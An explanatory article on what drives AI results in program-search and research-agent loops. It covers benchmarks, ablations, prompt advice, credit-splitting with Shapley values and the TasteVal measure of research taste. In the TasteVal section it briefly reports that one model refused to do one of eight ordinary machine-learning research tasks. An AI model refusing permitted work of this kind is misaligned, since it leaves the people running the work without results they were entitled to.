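The kissing number problem asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. None of the methods came close to AlphaEvolve's 593, or to the 592 that people had found earlier. Gideoni and colleagues note that models often write an arrangement directly instead of extending a known one, which is a poor way to start on this problem. They also argue that all the methods would probably reach the same limit with enough money, but their data don't test this for the kissing number.

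### Fifty programs per AtCoder problem, 24 hours per Kaggle task

On the ten problems of the lite version of *ALE-Bench*, each method generated 50 programs per problem. The set-up largely followed ShinkaEvolve's earlier experiment, in which the search started from ALE-Agent's best program. Each baseline beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the ten problems. If two methods were equally good, a given one would win at least eight out of ten about 5% of the time. The two baselines' results aren't independent, because the researchers compared both with the same ShinkaEvolve runs. The sequential baseline did poorly on ahc039, the fishing problem, where ShinkaEvolve had achieved its best result in the earlier experiment.

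The researchers suggest two explanations. ShinkaEvolve sometimes edits parts of a file when a full rewrite might achieve more, and it works strictly in sequence, so an unlucky early choice can affect everything that follows. Both problems matter more in a short search, and 50 programs may be too few for a rule that spreads effort among parents to help.

The third comparison used MLE-bench, a benchmark of past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to train the most accurate machine-learning models. It tested the baselines against AIDE, a system designed for Kaggle tasks that always tries to improve its best program so far. Each method had 24 hours and the same hardware. The sequential baseline beat AIDE on six of ten competitions, while independent sampling beat AIDE on only two. In these competitions, building on earlier programs seems to help, even if picking them at random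 works about as well as AIDE's method.

On Kaggle, first drafts almost never ran because the data had small quirks that the task descriptions didn't mention. The researchers therefore added a step to both baselines in which the model read the error messages and repaired each program until it worked. Error feedback was the only part of the loop they found they couldn't do without.

### Advice in the prompt

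ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing 26 circles gives the best known sum of radii, 2.635, and advice on how to reach it. The prompt suggests using circles of different sizes, with some in the corners and along the edges, and names a software package for optimizing the radii. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve three times with this prompt and three times with a minimal one. All three runs with the standard prompt reached ShinkaEvolve's published result, but only one run with the minimal prompt did.

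Six runs are too few to rule out chance. If the advice made no difference and four of the six runs were going to succeed anyway, all three runs with advice would be among the successful ones one time in five. Still, the advice is specific enough that a real effect is plausible. ShinkaEvolve's best-known result is beating AlphaEvolve on this problem with fewer than 150 programs, and some of that efficiency may therefore have come from the people who wrote the prompt.

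The same advice made the baselines worse, lowering independent sampling from 2.632 to 2.626 and the sequential baseline from 2.636 to 2.621. The researchers suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the prompt after watching where their own system went wrong. A warning about one method's common mistakes can be useless or distracting for a method that makes different ones. But in an earlier version of the work, a different kind of advice helped independent sampling match ShinkaEvolve's packing within 1,000 programs. That prompt contained a function that calculated the largest possible radii for given centres.

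A system can also look up such knowledge itself. DeepEvolve adds online research to a loop like AlphaEvolve's, and *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) compares the loop with and without that research. On a molecular property prediction task, the score rose from 0.791 to 0.797 without research and to 0.815 with it. On a different version of circle packing, the best score was 2.735 without research and 2.981 with it. In both cases, the model's existing knowledge seems to have limited the search more than the number of generations did.

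### Changing the space of possible solutions

People also decide what a candidate solution can look like. The uncertainty inequality in the table concerns a function f and its Fourier transform f̂, which describes f as a mixture of waves. Let A(f) be the distance from zero beyond which f is never negative. Under certain conditions, A(f) and A(f̂) can't both be very small, so there is a constant C such that

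A(f) × A(f̂) ≥ C.

Every valid function gives an upper bound on C, and the search looks for the function with the lowest product. AlphaEvolve's researchers considered only functions of the form

f(x) = e^(−πx²) × Σ αₙ H₄ₙ(√(2π) x),

where the H's are standard polynomials and the α's are numbers for the program to choose. They used the first four terms of the sum, as mathematicians had done before them. AlphaEvolve lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and ShinkaEvolve and both baselines found the same value.

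Gideoni and colleagues allowed eight terms and rescaled the polynomials to avoid rounding errors. All three methods they tested then reached a bound of 0.3482 on the same $20 budget. The change in formulation improved the bound by 0.0039, about 20 times as much as AlphaEvolve's search had.

They also tried making the search space smaller. When they limited the circles to a radius of at most 0.1, all three methods reached a total radius of 2.514, well below the usual 2.636. When they limited the functions in the minimum overlap problem to ten steps, every method reached 0.3824, which is worse than the best known 0.3809.

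This is good evidence that the formulation can matter far more than the search, but weaker evidence that the methods search equally well. When there are only a few numbers to choose, a standard optimizer inside the program can find the best values, so the search over programs adds little and all sensible methods should get the same result. In the larger search spaces of the kissing number problem and the problem on sums and differences of sets, the results varied, and AlphaEvolve's were the best.

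### AlphaEvolve's own ablations

Novikov and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about elaborate search. They removed parts of AlphaEvolve one at a time and measured how well it then found faster ways to multiply matrices. In one version, every prompt contained the same initial program instead of programs from the archive. In others, they left out the background information, stopped evolving the instructions in the prompt, allowed changes to only one function instead of the whole file, or replaced the mixture of models with a single small one. They tested only the first two changes on the kissing number problem.

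Removing any of the tested parts made the results worse. The researchers ran each version three times per target and plotted the scores against the share of the computing budget used, but they don't give final values, so it is hard to tell how much each part contributed. Using a small model with everything else unchanged also made the results worse, which shows that the search depended on having a stronger model.

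These results conflict less with the baseline experiments than they seem to. AlphaEvolve without its archive is close to independent sampling, so the ablation shows that reusing earlier programs helps on two hard problems. The ablation doesn't compare AlphaEvolve's way of choosing those programs with a simpler one, such as picking three at random. Gideoni and colleagues made that comparison, but with ShinkaEvolve instead of AlphaEvolve.

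*DeltaEvolve* (2026) directly tests how to choose earlier programs for the prompt. The standard version of the loop included the highest-scoring programs along with their scores. Hiding the scores did fairly little harm, but choosing programs at random, with their scores still visible, made performance collapse.

The sequential baseline also chooses at random but does well, probably because it draws only on successful programs from the latest generation. *DeltaEvolve*'s random version draws on the whole history, so it keeps reusing weak early programs. If this explanation is right, a loop needs some way to discard old programs, but dropping each generation after one use may be enough.

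The number of programs in the prompt may matter too. *CodeEvolve* (2025) used an open model with 30 billion weights. Its search beat AlphaEvolve's result when prompts included two or three other programs for inspiration, but not when they included none.

### Edit instructions and parent selection on MLE-bench

A search method determines which program to work on and what to ask the model to do with it. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) varied these two choices separately. They used 22 Kaggle competitions from MLE-bench and measured how often an agent would have won a medal. Most experiments used the open model DeepSeek R1, with 24 hours per attempt.

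They began with AIDE, which has separate instructions for drafting a program, debugging it and improving it. AIDE is greedy, always improving its best program. The researchers replaced this rule with Monte Carlo tree search, which starts at the top of the tree and repeatedly moves to the child with the highest value of

Q + c√(log N / n).

Q is the average score found through that child, n is the number of visits to the child, and N is the number of visits to its parent. Suppose N is 20, and one child has an average of 0.8 from ten visits while another has 0.7 from two. With c = 0, the search picks the first. With c = 0.25, their values are 0.94 and 1.01, so it picks the second, less explored child.

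When the agent used AIDE's instructions, changing c from 0 to 0.25 or 0.75 made almost no difference to the medal rate. An evolutionary search didn't help either. The agent did equally well without AIDE's memory, a running summary of earlier attempts.

The researchers then rewrote the instructions to request simple programs at first and more advanced ones once a program has several children. When the model is improving a program, its prompt includes notes only on other attempts to improve that program, which encourages it to try something different. When it is debugging, the prompt includes the whole chain of earlier fixes, so that the model doesn't undo and redo the same change. The instructions also encourage longer reasoning, and the model wrote about twice as much text. Part of the gain may therefore come from extra computation within the same 24 hours.

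| Change | Model | Effect on medal rate |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE in a new software and hardware environment | o1-preview | 35.2% to 45.9% |
| New instructions, still greedy | DeepSeek R1 | 39.8% to 45.5% |
| Tree search instead of greedy, with the new instructions | DeepSeek R1 | 45.5% to about 47% |
| Choosing the final program by its true test score | DeepSeek R1 | up 9 to 12 points |

The choice of parent had the smallest effect, and that effect may not be reliable, because the greedy and tree searches won medals about equally often with OpenAI's o3. The ranking of the methods also changed over time. Their results were level after ten hours and differed clearly only after 19, so a different method could have ranked first in a shorter experiment.

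A real entrant couldn't get the result in the last row of the table, because it requires seeing the test scores. The row shows how much the agents lost by relying on their validation scores, the same selection bias that affects contest loops. Submitting the three programs with the highest validation scores, and counting only the best result of the three, recovered about ten points. Toledo and colleagues conclude that search policy, instructions and evaluation have to improve together. This fits their finding that a more exploratory search gained nothing until they changed the instructions.

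A follow-up system in *AIRA_2* (2026), built with Gemini 3 models, outscored an average of 81.5% of human entrants across 30 competitions after 24 hours, compared with 72.7% for the strongest earlier system. Running it for 72 hours raised its average only to 83.1%.

### When improvements are hard to find

*FML-bench* (2026) may explain why elaborate search helps only in some experiments. It compares six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks, all using the same software to run experiments. A simple greedy agent came close to the best tree-search agent, and both were well ahead of the other four. Greedy search tended to do better on tasks where many different changes led to improvements, while tree search and evolution tended to do better where improvements were rare.

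To test this idea, the researchers built an agent that starts greedily and explores more widely once it stops improving. It beat all six of the other agents. The researchers also found that agents did better when they explored in a focused direction, but not significantly better when their programs varied more. The second finding weakens the case for putting great effort into keeping archives diverse, as some systems do.

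More structured reasoning doesn't necessarily help. The agent in *The Little Scientist* (2026) has to state a hypothesis and predict the result before each experiment, then fill in a worksheet comparing the prediction with the outcome. In an ablation, a minimal loop did as well, so this structure was not what made the agent work.

Evolution also depends on differences in score between programs. *Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement* (2026) describes using ShinkaEvolve with Claude Opus 4.7 to try to improve a published mathematical bound of 0.3554. Of 103 programs, 88 reproduced that value, 15 failed and none improved it. The model made only cosmetic edits to the starting program and never attempted a different proof. Because every valid program had the same score, the scores did not distinguish the four islands from one another.

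Proofs are an extreme case, because a proof checker reports only whether a proof is complete. *ProofEvolve* (2026) breaks a theorem into smaller claims and gives partial credit for each one that the checker accepts. It solved an average of 57.8% of the problems across three benchmarks, while two other search systems using the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, solved 50.5% and 45.9%. Its lead was largest on a set of olympiad-style problems whose proofs often combine several smaller results, where it solved 53.3% and the runner-up solved 36.7%. On that set and one other, 16 attempts per problem without any such search solved nothing. These comparisons come from the system's developers, but the margins are much wider than those between search policies on Kaggle tasks, and the model is from 2026.

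### Nine Erdős problems with and without evolution

Gideoni and colleagues expect their findings to hold at much larger budgets. They cite a similar comparison in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, in which Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) spent hundreds of dollars per problem. That comparison used open questions from a collection by Erdős and his collaborators, with the proof checker Lean as the evaluator.

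The basic agent consists of several copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro that don't share their work. Each copy edits a partial proof, reads Lean's error messages and tries again. At the end of a session, it leaves notes in the file for its next session.

The full agent adds AlphaProof, a specialized theorem prover that can fill gaps in a proof, and an evolutionary search with a shared archive of unfinished proofs. Because Lean provides no measure of which unfinished proof is most promising, a cheaper model ranks them seven at a time, and the software turns the rankings into Elo ratings. The software then uses a formula similar to TTT-Discover's to pick the next proof to work on, favouring those with high ratings and few visits.

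The full agent attempted 353 problems and solved nine. The researchers then ran four versions of the agent on those nine problems. Ten copies of the model worked on each attempt, and the table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Erdős problem | Basic | With AlphaProof | With evolution | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 10% | 20% | 0% | 50% |
| 152 | 80% | 80% | 30% | 10% |
| 138 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
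| 12(i) | 100% | 100% | 70% | 80% |
| Other five, on average | 100% | 100% | 94% | 96% |

The basic agent solved all nine problems. Adding only evolution never improved on the basic agent's results and often made them worse. But on problem 125, the full agent succeeded in five of ten attempts, and the basic agent in one of ten. Neither AlphaProof nor evolution achieved this alone, so an ablation that tested only one addition at a time would have missed the benefit of combining them. On problem 152, the basic agent did better than the full agent. With ten attempts per version, differences of 10 or 20 percentage points could easily be luck, but the differences on problems 125 and 152 are larger.

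The cost results were similar. Compared with the basic agent, the full agent found proofs at a fifth to half the cost on problems 125 and 138, but at about twice the cost on the others. When Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the full agent with a single copy of the model, it did worse than the basic agent. They infer that the archive is useful for coordinating several workers but has little value for one.

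The nine problems were chosen because the full agent had already solved them, which should favour the full agent and makes the basic agent's success more impressive. But nobody ran the basic agent on the other 344 problems, where it might have solved some that the full agent missed. The evidence for simple methods at larger budgets is therefore good on most of these nine problems, with the exception of problem 125.

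The researchers were surprised by how well the basic agent did. Simple loops had performed poorly on competition problems when they planned the project, so they used the full agent for the expensive sweep. They attribute the change partly to Lean's feedback and partly to better language models. Versions of the basic agent with two smaller Gemini models solved none of the nine problems, even with 100 attempts at each. The researchers expect that the full agent's remaining advantage on the hardest problems may also shrink if models keep improving.

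## Changing the model while the search stays the same

The opposite experiment keeps the search and replaces the model. Romera-Paredes and colleagues did this with FunSearch in 2023, comparing Codey with StarCoder, an open model for writing code. Their results didn't depend much on which model they used, as long as it had trained on enough code. That makes sense, since FunSearch ran a million programs and gave the model little information. AlphaEvolve puts much more into each prompt, and it did worse when one small model replaced its usual pair of models.

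### Comparing models on ALE-Bench

In the plain four-hour loop on *ALE-Bench*, o4-mini averaged 303 points more than GPT-4.1 mini, with just over half as many responses. OpenAI released both models in April 2025, but only o4-mini works through a problem at length before it replies.

At that time, the search mattered at least as much as the model. Sakana AI ranks the standard models in this loop at about the middle of the human field, and ALE-Agent in the top 6.8%.

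Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, charts *ALE-Bench* results using scores from the benchmark's public leaderboard. Differences between entries can be attributed to the models only if everything else was the same. Changes to the test alone can move a model's score by more than those 303 points.

| What changes | Model | Average performance |
|---|---|---|
| the model, in the same loop | GPT-4.1 mini to o4-mini | 1,217 to 1,520 |
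| one try to a four-hour loop | GPT-4.1 mini | 769 to 1,217 |
| plain loop to OpenHands, on the lite problems | o4-mini | 1,411 to 859 |
| all 40 problems to the lite 10 | o4-mini | 1,520 to 1,411 |

The programming language matters too, because an annealing program in C++ can try many times more changes within a two-second limit than the same program in Python.

Even when the settings match, a newer model may score higher partly because its training data included solutions to the contest problems. All 40 contests took place before AHC047 in May 2025, and AtCoder makes entrants' programs public after each contest. The training data of a 2026 model may therefore include winning solutions to every problem in the benchmark, while that of an early 2025 model is likely to include fewer. The benchmark is better suited to comparing models of about the same age, or different searches with one model.

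### Two models on a fibre-network problem

A problem with no solutions online reduces this risk. *Fable 5 vs. GPT-5.6 Sol on an NP-Hard Problem* (Azam, July 2026) uses one that Azam had worked on as a student in 2018. The program has to connect terminals in three French cities to distribution hubs through loops of cable with short branches, using as little cable as possible. Azam calls the problem unpublished, although he had already written an article about using it as a benchmark.

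He gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 30 minutes per run. Each model did three ordinary runs and three with /goal, a built-in command that keeps an agent working until it meets a stated goal. The table gives each run's total cable length, so lower is better.

| Model | Ordinary runs | Runs with /goal |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 32,197; 32,516; 32,446 | 31,934; 32,324; 35,178 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33,581; 35,539; 33,663 | 39,371; 32,703; 33,313 |

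In the ordinary runs, Fable 5's average was 5.5% lower than Sol's (lower is better), and its worst run beat Sol's best. If the two models were equally good, Fable 5 would take the top three places by chance one time in 20. Fable 5 ran in Claude Code and Sol ran in Codex, which may explain part of the difference.

The /goal command lowered the length in four of the six pairs of runs, but it made the average worse for both models because the two failures were large. In Claude Code, a small model reads the conversation after each turn and decides whether the agent has met the goal. This small model can't run code or open files, so it can't determine whether more searching would help. Azam found that the extra work sometimes only developed a bad idea further.

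The ordinary setting scored better than /goal on average, so it is the better choice for an entrant who makes only one run. But an entrant who made three runs and kept the best would have done better using /goal with either model, because the /goal runs varied more.

### Single agents on open optimization problems

In November 2026, Rybin used even less scaffolding in *GPT 6.2 Astra is superhuman in mathematical optimization*. He took open problems from public libraries and gave each one to a single agent running OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Each agent received a three-sentence prompt and a file with the objective and constraints, and worked for about 30 minutes on average.

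Ten of the problems came from MIPLIB, a collection of mixed-integer linear programs. In these problems, the objective and constraints are linear, and some variables must be whole numbers. Bin packing fits this form, with a variable for each pair of item and bin that is 1 if the item goes into that bin and 0 otherwise.

Solving a problem of this kind takes a good solution and a proof that nothing better exists. Suppose three items of size 6 must go into bins that hold 10. Putting each item in its own bin uses three bins, so three is an upper bound. To find a lower bound, standard software first drops the whole-number requirement, which allows items to be split. The 18 units would then fit into 1.8 bins, so any real packing needs at least two. To close the gap between two and three, the software divides the problem into cases, such as whether the first two items share a bin, and calculates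 a bound for each. A large problem can have too many cases to work through.

A specialized argument can avoid all that. No two items of size 6 fit in one bin, so three such items need three bins. Developers of commercial solvers have built in many such shortcuts, but without knowing which problem a customer would bring. Rybin's prompt told the agent to design custom algorithms for its specific problem.

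The first five tests on MIPLIB gave these results, according to Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra solves mathematical optimization challenges* (2026).

| Problem | Result | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| assign1-10-4 | proved the optimum | 11 |
| bppc6-06 | proved the optimum | 20 |
| bab3 | proved the optimum | 34 |
| momentum3 | better solution and better lower bound | 150 |
| comp12-2idx | no improvement | 150 |

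The problem bab3 is a vehicle-routing problem with 393,800 variables. On bppc6-06, a packing problem, the commercial solver Gurobi found a solution with a value of 208 in 2019, after about 11 hours on 48 processor threads. The agent took 20 minutes to prove that 208 is the best possible value. These times are for different tasks, because Gurobi had to find the solution and the agent could start from it.

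Rybin reports similar success in other libraries. The agents solved ten open problems in semidefinite programming, where a matrix of variables must satisfy a generalized form of non-negativity. They also greatly improved the lower bounds on nonlinear problems and had no particular difficulty with problems that had millions of variables.

The results are too narrow to support his conclusion that a single Astra agent outperforms all human-designed software at finding and proving optimal solutions. He chose problems that conventional software had failed to solve, which excludes the many that a solver finishes in seconds. The agents could search the internet, and the optimal solutions to a few of the problems were already in the literature. They also used open-source solvers for parts of the work, so the comparison is between conventional software alone and an agent that can use it. Even so,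 proving three long-open optima in 11 to 34 minutes each is a remarkable result for so little scaffolding.

In another test, the agent achieved the low training loss it was asked for, but that target didn't measure how well the network would classify new images. Rybin gave the agent a neural network for classifying small images and asked for bounds on the training loss plus a penalty for large weights. The agent got every training image right without using a graphics processor or the standard training methods. On new images, the network was about 70% accurate, compared with 85% for a normally trained one.

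### When the model directs the search

An agent like Rybin's still runs a search loop, but the model also makes the decisions that people write into the seven-line loop, such as which program to build on, how to test it and when to stop.

On a packing problem, for example, the agent might write a quick heuristic and see it get stuck at 209 bins. It might then notice that most items are larger than half a bin, stop looking for better packings and try to prove that fewer bins can't work. A loop that only keeps the highest-scoring packing program has no step for changing its goal like this. The agent's files and the text of its session serve as its archive of earlier attempts.

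This makes it harder to change the model while keeping the search the same. A new model in FunSearch's loop gets the same prompts under the same rules, so any difference in the results comes from the model. In an open-ended agent, a new model also changes the search, even if researchers hold the tools, prompt and budget fixed. It may run more tests, give up sooner or spend an hour on analysis before writing any code. OpenAI's small harness in the 2026 algorithm final has the same problem.

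Rybin used his results to question the need for large teams of agents. He writes that Anthropic had reported similar results on MIPLIB two weeks earlier using 300 agents running Fable 5.2, and that his own tests show one agent and a short time limit are enough. But his comparison changes the model as well as the number of agents, and he doesn't say whether the problems were the same. He also didn't try an older model with the same prompt, so his tests can't show how much of the success is due to Astra.

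Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a larger team of 1,000 agents, which wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. Anthropic had produced the first such proof in September 2026 with dozens of agents, an earlier model and a researcher's guidance. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. Anthropic solved that problem with Prove2Me, a platform that recorded how each statement depended on smaller ones and which statements were ready to work on.

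The November team had no such platform, and no researcher directed it. Each agent had a command line, a file editor and Lean, and the team shared a code repository and an ordinary database. Anthropic named one agent the lead and told it to divide the work among the other 999. The agents used the database to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work.

| | September | November |
|---|---|---|
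| Agents | dozens | 1,000 |
| Coordination | Prove2Me and a researcher | lead agent and a general database |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | about 6 billion | about 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | about 1.9 million |

The larger number of agents partly explains the shorter time, but it can't explain the drop in tokens, since that figure covers the whole team. A better model is one possible reason. Another is that the November team began with 59 intermediate milestones and 47 lemmas that the September project had already proved, so it had much less to discover. The experiment shows that a current model can coordinate a huge team with general tools, at least when it has a good outline of the work. At $40 per million output tokens, the price given in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the output alone would cost about $80,000.

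### TasteVal: choosing experiments for a fixed coding agent

When a model directs its own search, it may succeed because it chooses well or because it writes and tests code quickly. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates these abilities. It defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. The benchmark sets the problem and measures how well the model designs experiments and interprets the results.

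It divides the work between two agents. The Researcher, which is the model under test, describes an experiment in words. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 graphics processor and reports back. The Researcher never sees the code and can't run experiments itself. A monitor checks each description to make sure it leaves no research decisions to the Coder, and another checks the Coder's reports.

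There are eight machine learning tasks, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. Jaffe and Sherburn keep them secret so that no model can train on them, but they published a similar task that they didn't use. In the published task, the Researcher must choose 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web pages in nine languages. A small language model trains on the selection, and the score is that model's average error across the languages, weighted equally.

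In the sample, the pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin and 12 million of Zulu. The Researcher's first experiment gives each language 55.5 million tokens, so the Zulu text repeats more than four times. The results include a separate error for each language. The Researcher must then decide whether to spend the next few hours reducing the repetition, filtering out spam or changing the order of the documents.

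Each attempt has 40 hours of processor time, within a limit of 120 hours of elapsed time. The Researcher sees validation scores during the attempt, but the final result comes from a hidden test set, which removes most of the selection bias.

Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who had recently worked at organizations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each one to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours. The experts then took the Researcher's role with the same Coder and budgets, but without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

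### How the compute multiplier works

The main measure, the compute multiplier, is the processor time the expert needs to reach a given score divided by the time the model needs. The two rarely finish with the same score, so the comparison uses the lower final score. If the expert finishes lower after 40 hours and the model reached that score after 20, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model finishes lower after 40 hours and the expert reached that score after 4, the multiplier is 4/40 = 0.1.

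Jaffe and Sherburn take the geometric mean of the multipliers over six runs per task and then over the tasks, so that a 4 and a 0.25 average to 1. Early models did too badly for a useful direct comparison with the experts. The newest ones can pass the expert's final score early, after which further progress doesn't affect the multiplier. They therefore compare each model with a reference from about the same time (GPT-4, Claude Opus 5.0 or the expert) and convert the result to a multiplier relative to the expert. If a model is twice as efficient as Opus 5.0, and Opus 5.0 is 1.1 times as efficient as the expert, the model's multiplier is 2.2.

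Of the 20 models tested, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3. GPT-4, from 2023, had 0.03, and OpenAI's o1 had 0.07, so the expert would have needed less than three hours to match what o1 achieved in 40. The multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

The 95% interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.15 to 4.37. It is wide because multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude between tasks and because Opus 5.5 refused to do one of the eight. Still, the whole interval lies above 1, and the method favours the humans in one respect, since it compares the model's average over several runs with the best human attempt at each task.

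The leading models' final scores, measured on a scale from a naive baseline to the expert's result, have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout the period, without the same acceleration. Both trends can hold because scores usually rise more slowly as an attempt goes on. Suppose the expert scores 0.9 after 20 hours and 1.0 after 40, and each doubling of time adds 0.1. A model that is always 0.1 ahead reaches 1.0 in 20 hours, so its multiplier is 2. A model that is always 0.2 ahead reaches 1.0 in 10 hours, so its multiplier is 4, but its final score after 40 hours is only 9% higher, at 1.2 instead of 1.1.

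### Why this measures judgment more directly than a contest rank

ALE-Agent won AHC058 with thousands of model calls, and contest rankings don't reward using fewer. In TasteVal, every experiment uses up processor time and only one can run at a time, so testing an unpromising idea leaves the Researcher less time to test better ones. Every Researcher uses the same Coder, so a model can't gain an advantage by writing faster programs.

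Dividing the work doesn't seem to worsen models' results. Jaffe and Sherburn ran Opus 4.8 both as the Researcher and as a single agent that wrote its own code. Its multiplier was 0.84 as the Researcher and 0.80 as the single agent, a difference well within the margin of error, although the single agent did about three times as many training runs.

In a further test, researchers asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from earlier attempts, given a description of each experiment and the results that came before it. They measured each error relative to how much scores had been changing in that attempt, so an error of 0.01 counts as 0.5 if scores typically moved by 0.02. Repeating the last score gives an average error of 0.608, and random variation in training and scoring keeps the average error from falling below about 0.211. The best models' errors are about halfway between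 the two, so these models can partly predict an experiment's result but still have to run it.

TasteVal limits a Researcher's experiments but lets it reason at any length between them, and Opus 5.0's multiplier rose as it used more tokens. In one version, the software made the model keep reasoning while an experiment ran until it had written at least 200,000 tokens. It then often predicted results and stated what would make it abandon an idea. Its multiplier was 1.38 times as high as before, though the interval, 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1, which would mean no improvement. A high multiplier may therefore reflect extensive reasoning as well as good instincts.

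### Where experts still do better, and what TasteVal leaves out

In the strongest human attempts, people first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, which made it easier to mistake luck for progress. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, whereas people usually changed one thing at a time, and it seldom abandoned an idea halfway through.

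Most of the successful attempts combined known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the final submissions by originality. Of these, 72% combined published techniques, 20% tuned an existing recipe and 8% changed a technique in some structural way. None contained a newly invented component, and neither did the experts' submissions. TasteVal therefore shows that Opus 5.5 is good at choosing and adapting known ideas, but it provides little evidence about whether the model can invent new ones.

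Every task also provides a fast, reliable score, as a contest does. To see how much this helps, the researchers hid the scoring method and the validation set on four tasks, so the models had to build their own tests. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because the experts had worked with the scores visible.

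The tasks are small compared with research at a leading AI company, where many experiments run at once on far more processors. But an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, while an expert's cost $9,123, mostly in salary, so the model could do much more on an expert's budget.

TasteVal's largest omission is choosing which problem to work on, since it always supplies one. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark comes closer to testing this skill. The model is given 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and must pick the one in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. The benchmark has no results from carrying out the proposals, so a model scores well by sharing the experts' preferences, even if those wouldn't lead to good research. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time, so a model could disagree with nearly a quarter of them and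 still do as well as a person.

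## Dividing the credit between model, search and evaluator

A better model may improve results more inside a search loop than outside it, so an experiment that changes only the model or only the search can't show how much credit each deserves. That requires at least four cases, with a weaker and a stronger model each tested with and without the loop. *ALE-Bench* contains several of these four-way comparisons.

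### Four results from ALE-Bench

Imajuku and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini on all 40 problems in two settings. In the one-shot setting, a model could try again only if its program failed. The refinement setting is the plain four-hour loop.

| Average performance | One-shot | Four-hour loop | Gain from the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 769 | 1,217 | 448 |
| o4-mini | 841 | 1,520 | 679 |
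| Gain from the better model | 72 | 303 | |

With the loop, o4-mini scored 751 points more than GPT-4.1 mini did without it. If we change the model first and then add the loop, the model adds 72 points and the loop adds 679. If we add the loop first, it adds 448 and the model adds 303. Both splits are correct. They differ by 231 points because o4-mini gained that much more from the loop than GPT-4.1 mini did. Those points require both o4-mini and the loop, so the credit each gets depends on which we add first.

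The Shapley value, a method from game theory, produces one figure by averaging over the possible orders. With n parts, the credit for part i is

φ_i = (1/n!) × Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)],

where the sum runs over all n! orders, P is the set of parts added before i, and v is the result with those parts in place. With two parts there are two orders. The loop gets (448 + 679)/2 = 563.5 points and the better model gets (72 + 303)/2 = 187.5, a split of 75% to 25%. In effect, each part gets half of the 231 points that depend on the combination. Splitting them equally is a convention, and other conventions would be just as consistent with the data.

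The figures are also imprecise, because each model had only one run per problem. In the loop, o4-mini did better on 32 of the 40 problems, and its 303-point lead has a standard error of about 61 points across problems. The one-shot lead of 72 points is less certain. It comes from programs in C++, and the lead was 200 points in Python and 135 in Rust. If the true one-shot lead is the average of the three, about 136, the model's credit rises from 187.5 to about 220.

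### Other models and another scaffold

The split changes when other models are compared. Imajuku and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Pro, which rose from 832 to 1,352 with the loop, and DeepSeek-R1, which rose from 760 to 1,220. They also tested three of the four models in the coding agent OpenHands. The table applies the same averaging to five comparisons.

| Change of model | Scaffold added | Total gain | Credit to scaffold | Credit to model |
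|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini to o4-mini | plain loop | 751 | 563.5 | 187.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini to Gemini 2.5 Pro | plain loop | 583 | 484 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to o4-mini | plain loop | 688 | 599.5 | 88.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini to DeepSeek-R1 | plain loop | 451 | 454 | −3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini to o4-mini | OpenHands | 149 | −33.5 | 182.5 |

DeepSeek-R1 was no better on average than GPT-4.1 mini in either setting, so it gets no credit. Part of the reason is that, on some problems, it often failed to write the summary of its attempts that the next request was supposed to include, so it kept losing its earlier work. This weakness can't show up in a one-shot test because there is no next request.

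The model's share of the credit also depends largely on which two models are compared, and those in the table are fairly close in ability. The one-shot averages of the 22 models that Imajuku and colleagues tested in C++ ranged from 410 to 1,044. That 634-point range is larger than the loop's gain for three of the four models in the refinement setting. Comparing the highest-scoring model with the lowest would give the model much more of the credit, but neither of them ran in the loop.

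OpenHands gets a negative share because GPT-4.1 mini averaged 625 with it, 144 points less than in the one-shot setting, while o4-mini gained only 77. Components of a scaffold can also have negative shares. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components with a small language model. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, tool use raised the score by an average of 0.177 on a 0-to-1 scale, and planning lowered it by 0.029. On school mathematics problems, the best combination used three components and got 43% right, while all five together got 24%. Each extra component doubles the number of combinations, so ten components would have 1,024.

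### Counting the evaluator separately

The plain loop combines search, meaning repeated attempts, with an evaluator that scores them. Counting the two separately changes the division of credit again. Suppose that neither adds anything without the other, since search alone provides no way to tell which program is best, and an evaluator alone leaves only one program to submit.

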